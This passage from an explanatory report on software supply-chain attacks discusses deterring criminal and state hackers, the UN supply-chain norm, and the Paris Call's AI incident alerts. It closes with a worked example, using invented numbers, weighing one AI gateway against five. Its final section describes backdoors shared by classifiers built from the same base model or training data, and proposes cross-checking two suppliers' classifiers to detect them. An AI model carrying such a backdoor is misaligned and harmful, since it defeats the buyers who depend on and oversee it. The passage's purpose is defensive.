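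Sherman also recommends that organisations "Know Your Supplier", as banks must know their customers. For example, if a university offers a dataset, a buyer should ask whether the university made it or only hosts files that anyone can upload. A large customer can insist on answers, but a volunteer maintainer has no contract with it and no obligation to reply.

### Putting pressure on attackers

#### Criminals

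Police can arrest criminals who live in countries that cooperate with the investigation, as the Australian charges against two alleged TeamPCP members show. The threat of arrest may especially deter people tempted to enter a contest like TeamPCP's, because they would risk prison for a $1,000 prize and the hope of selling what they found.

Arrests work less well when suspects live in a country that refuses to extradite them. Police can still seize servers and money abroad, or wait for a suspect to travel.

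#### North Korea

North Korea's hackers work for their government, so their own police won't arrest them. The US government imposed sanctions on BlueNoroff, another name for Sapphire Sleet, in September 2019, more than six years before the axios attack. The sanctions make it illegal for Americans to do business with the group, but its members don't need American customers or bank accounts to steal cryptocurrency.

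Seizing the money has a more direct effect. After hackers took $6.43 billion from Binance in October 2026, a theft the FBI blames on North Korea, companies froze about 44% of the money. The remaining $3.6 billion was more than twice North Korea's estimated total for 2024, so the theft was very profitable even after the freeze. Speed matters because the money is harder to freeze once the thieves convert it into ether.

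Police can also arrest helpers in other countries. In July 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for running a laptop farm for North Korean workers. Such arrests make it harder to place workers abroad, though they don't affect a hacker who deceives a maintainer over a video call.

International enforcement has weakened. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The United States and ten other countries set up their own monitoring team later that year, but it doesn't have the UN's authority.

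#### Espionage services

Governments respond to spying mainly by exposing it, expelling diplomats and imposing sanctions. In April 2021, the United States formally blamed Russia's SVR for the SolarWinds hack, expelled ten Russian diplomatic staff and sanctioned several Russian technology companies. The SVR kept hacking technology suppliers. In January 2024, Microsoft discovered that the SVR had been reading the email of some senior Microsoft employees.

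Exposing a spying operation can disrupt it even if the accused government admits nothing. When investigators publish the spies' server addresses and descriptions of their malware, other victims can search their own networks for signs of both, and the spies have to replace their tools.

Diplomacy may work better when both sides want something. In September 2015, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that their governments would not hack to steal business secrets for their own companies. The agreement did not forbid ordinary espionage, which both countries practise. The security company FireEye later reported a large fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall had begun before the agreement. By 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

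### The UN norm on supply chains

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one norm, states should take "reasonable steps to ensure the integrity of the supply chain" and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of harmful hidden functions. The UN General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms, and two UN groups reaffirmed them in 2021.

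Russian military hackers sent out NotPetya through M.E.Doc's updates less than two years after the experts agreed. The malicious SolarWinds updates followed in 2020.

The norm is voluntary and carries no penalty. It doesn't define "reasonable steps", and no UN body investigates whether a state has broken it. A state can deny responsibility, and a public accusation needs strong evidence of who was responsible, which may take months to gather. Spies may also think the information they gain is worth the criticism. The norm doesn't apply to criminals, although it could encourage their governments to act against them.

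An international standard against poisoning software updates can help governments respond to attacks. A country harmed by a poisoned update can point out that the attacker's government accepted the standard, and may find it easier to get allies to join a public accusation. A treaty with inspections would be much harder to negotiate, because inspectors could not easily tell whether a state was preparing to attack a package, and few intelligence services would let them look.

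### Incident alerts in the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, promises better warnings about serious cyber incidents and cases in which people lose control of an AI system. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says that governments, researchers and developers "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems".

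The declaration's signatories "recognize the value" of improving existing reports and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadline for sending an alert and doesn't specify who would receive it. The Cyber Resilience Act is much more precise, but it applies only to products sold in the EU.

According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

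Published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies and says the declaration is open to new endorsements. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

OpenAI and Mistral signed six months after the same worm infected their developers' devices. Microsoft's signature could also be useful because Microsoft owns GitHub, which runs npm. An alert from npm could reach AI companies while they still have time to replace stolen credentials.

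Google is absent, but it already publishes research on TeamPCP and North Korean groups and belongs to Akrites. The absence of the United States and China is more serious, because many leading AI companies are American and governments may be reluctant to share confidential evidence about state hackers with companies alone.

### Fewer components or more variety?

AI laboratories and defence buyers can use a few components and guard them well, or use a wider variety so that one failure harms fewer users.

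The case for using fewer components is that security work is expensive. A team can examine each package more closely if it has 50 to check rather than 500, and it can replace credentials faster after an attack because it has fewer places to search. A popular component is also more likely to have paid maintainers and outsiders who notice malicious code quickly.

Using a variety of components limits the damage when one fails, as even a well-guarded component can. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had attacked the company. Variety also makes an attack less worthwhile, because the attacker has to compromise several components to reach the same number of users.

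Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations need an AI gateway. They can all use one well-guarded gateway, or split equally among five with less money for security. The table assumes that attacks on the five gateways are independent.

| | One gateway | Five gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a successful attack on each gateway | 2% | 5% |
| Organisations affected in an average year | 20 | 50 |
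| Chance of at least one successful attack in a year | 2% | 23% |
| Chance that attacks affect all 1,000 in the same year | 2% | About 1 in 3 million |

Using a single gateway leads to less harm on average, but variety makes a disaster that affects everyone much less likely. A government might accept more small incidents to reduce the risk of losing every military system at once.

Real components are rarely independent. All five gateways could include the same poisoned package, especially one as common as axios. Credentials stolen through one product can also let attackers compromise another that shares no code with it. Buying from five companies therefore provides less protection than the table suggests, unless the buyer also checks each gateway's dependencies and build tools.

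The best choice also depends on whether the buyer worries more about theft or about losing a service. A laboratory that wants to keep its model weights secret has good reason to give few components access to them. If all five gateways had access, one successful attack could be enough to steal the weights, and the yearly risk would be 23% instead of 2%.

An armed force that needs a service to keep working has a better reason to use a variety of products, because it can switch to another gateway if one fails. It could also use two image classifiers from different suppliers and have a person check any picture that the two classify differently. This would make a backdoor in one of them easier to notice.

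Buying classifiers from two suppliers works only if the classifiers don't have the same backdoor. They could share one if both suppliers started from the same free model or bought training data from the same contractor. Sherman warns that a company supplying important AI data can become a single point of failure. A defence buyer should therefore ask each supplier where its base model and training data came from.
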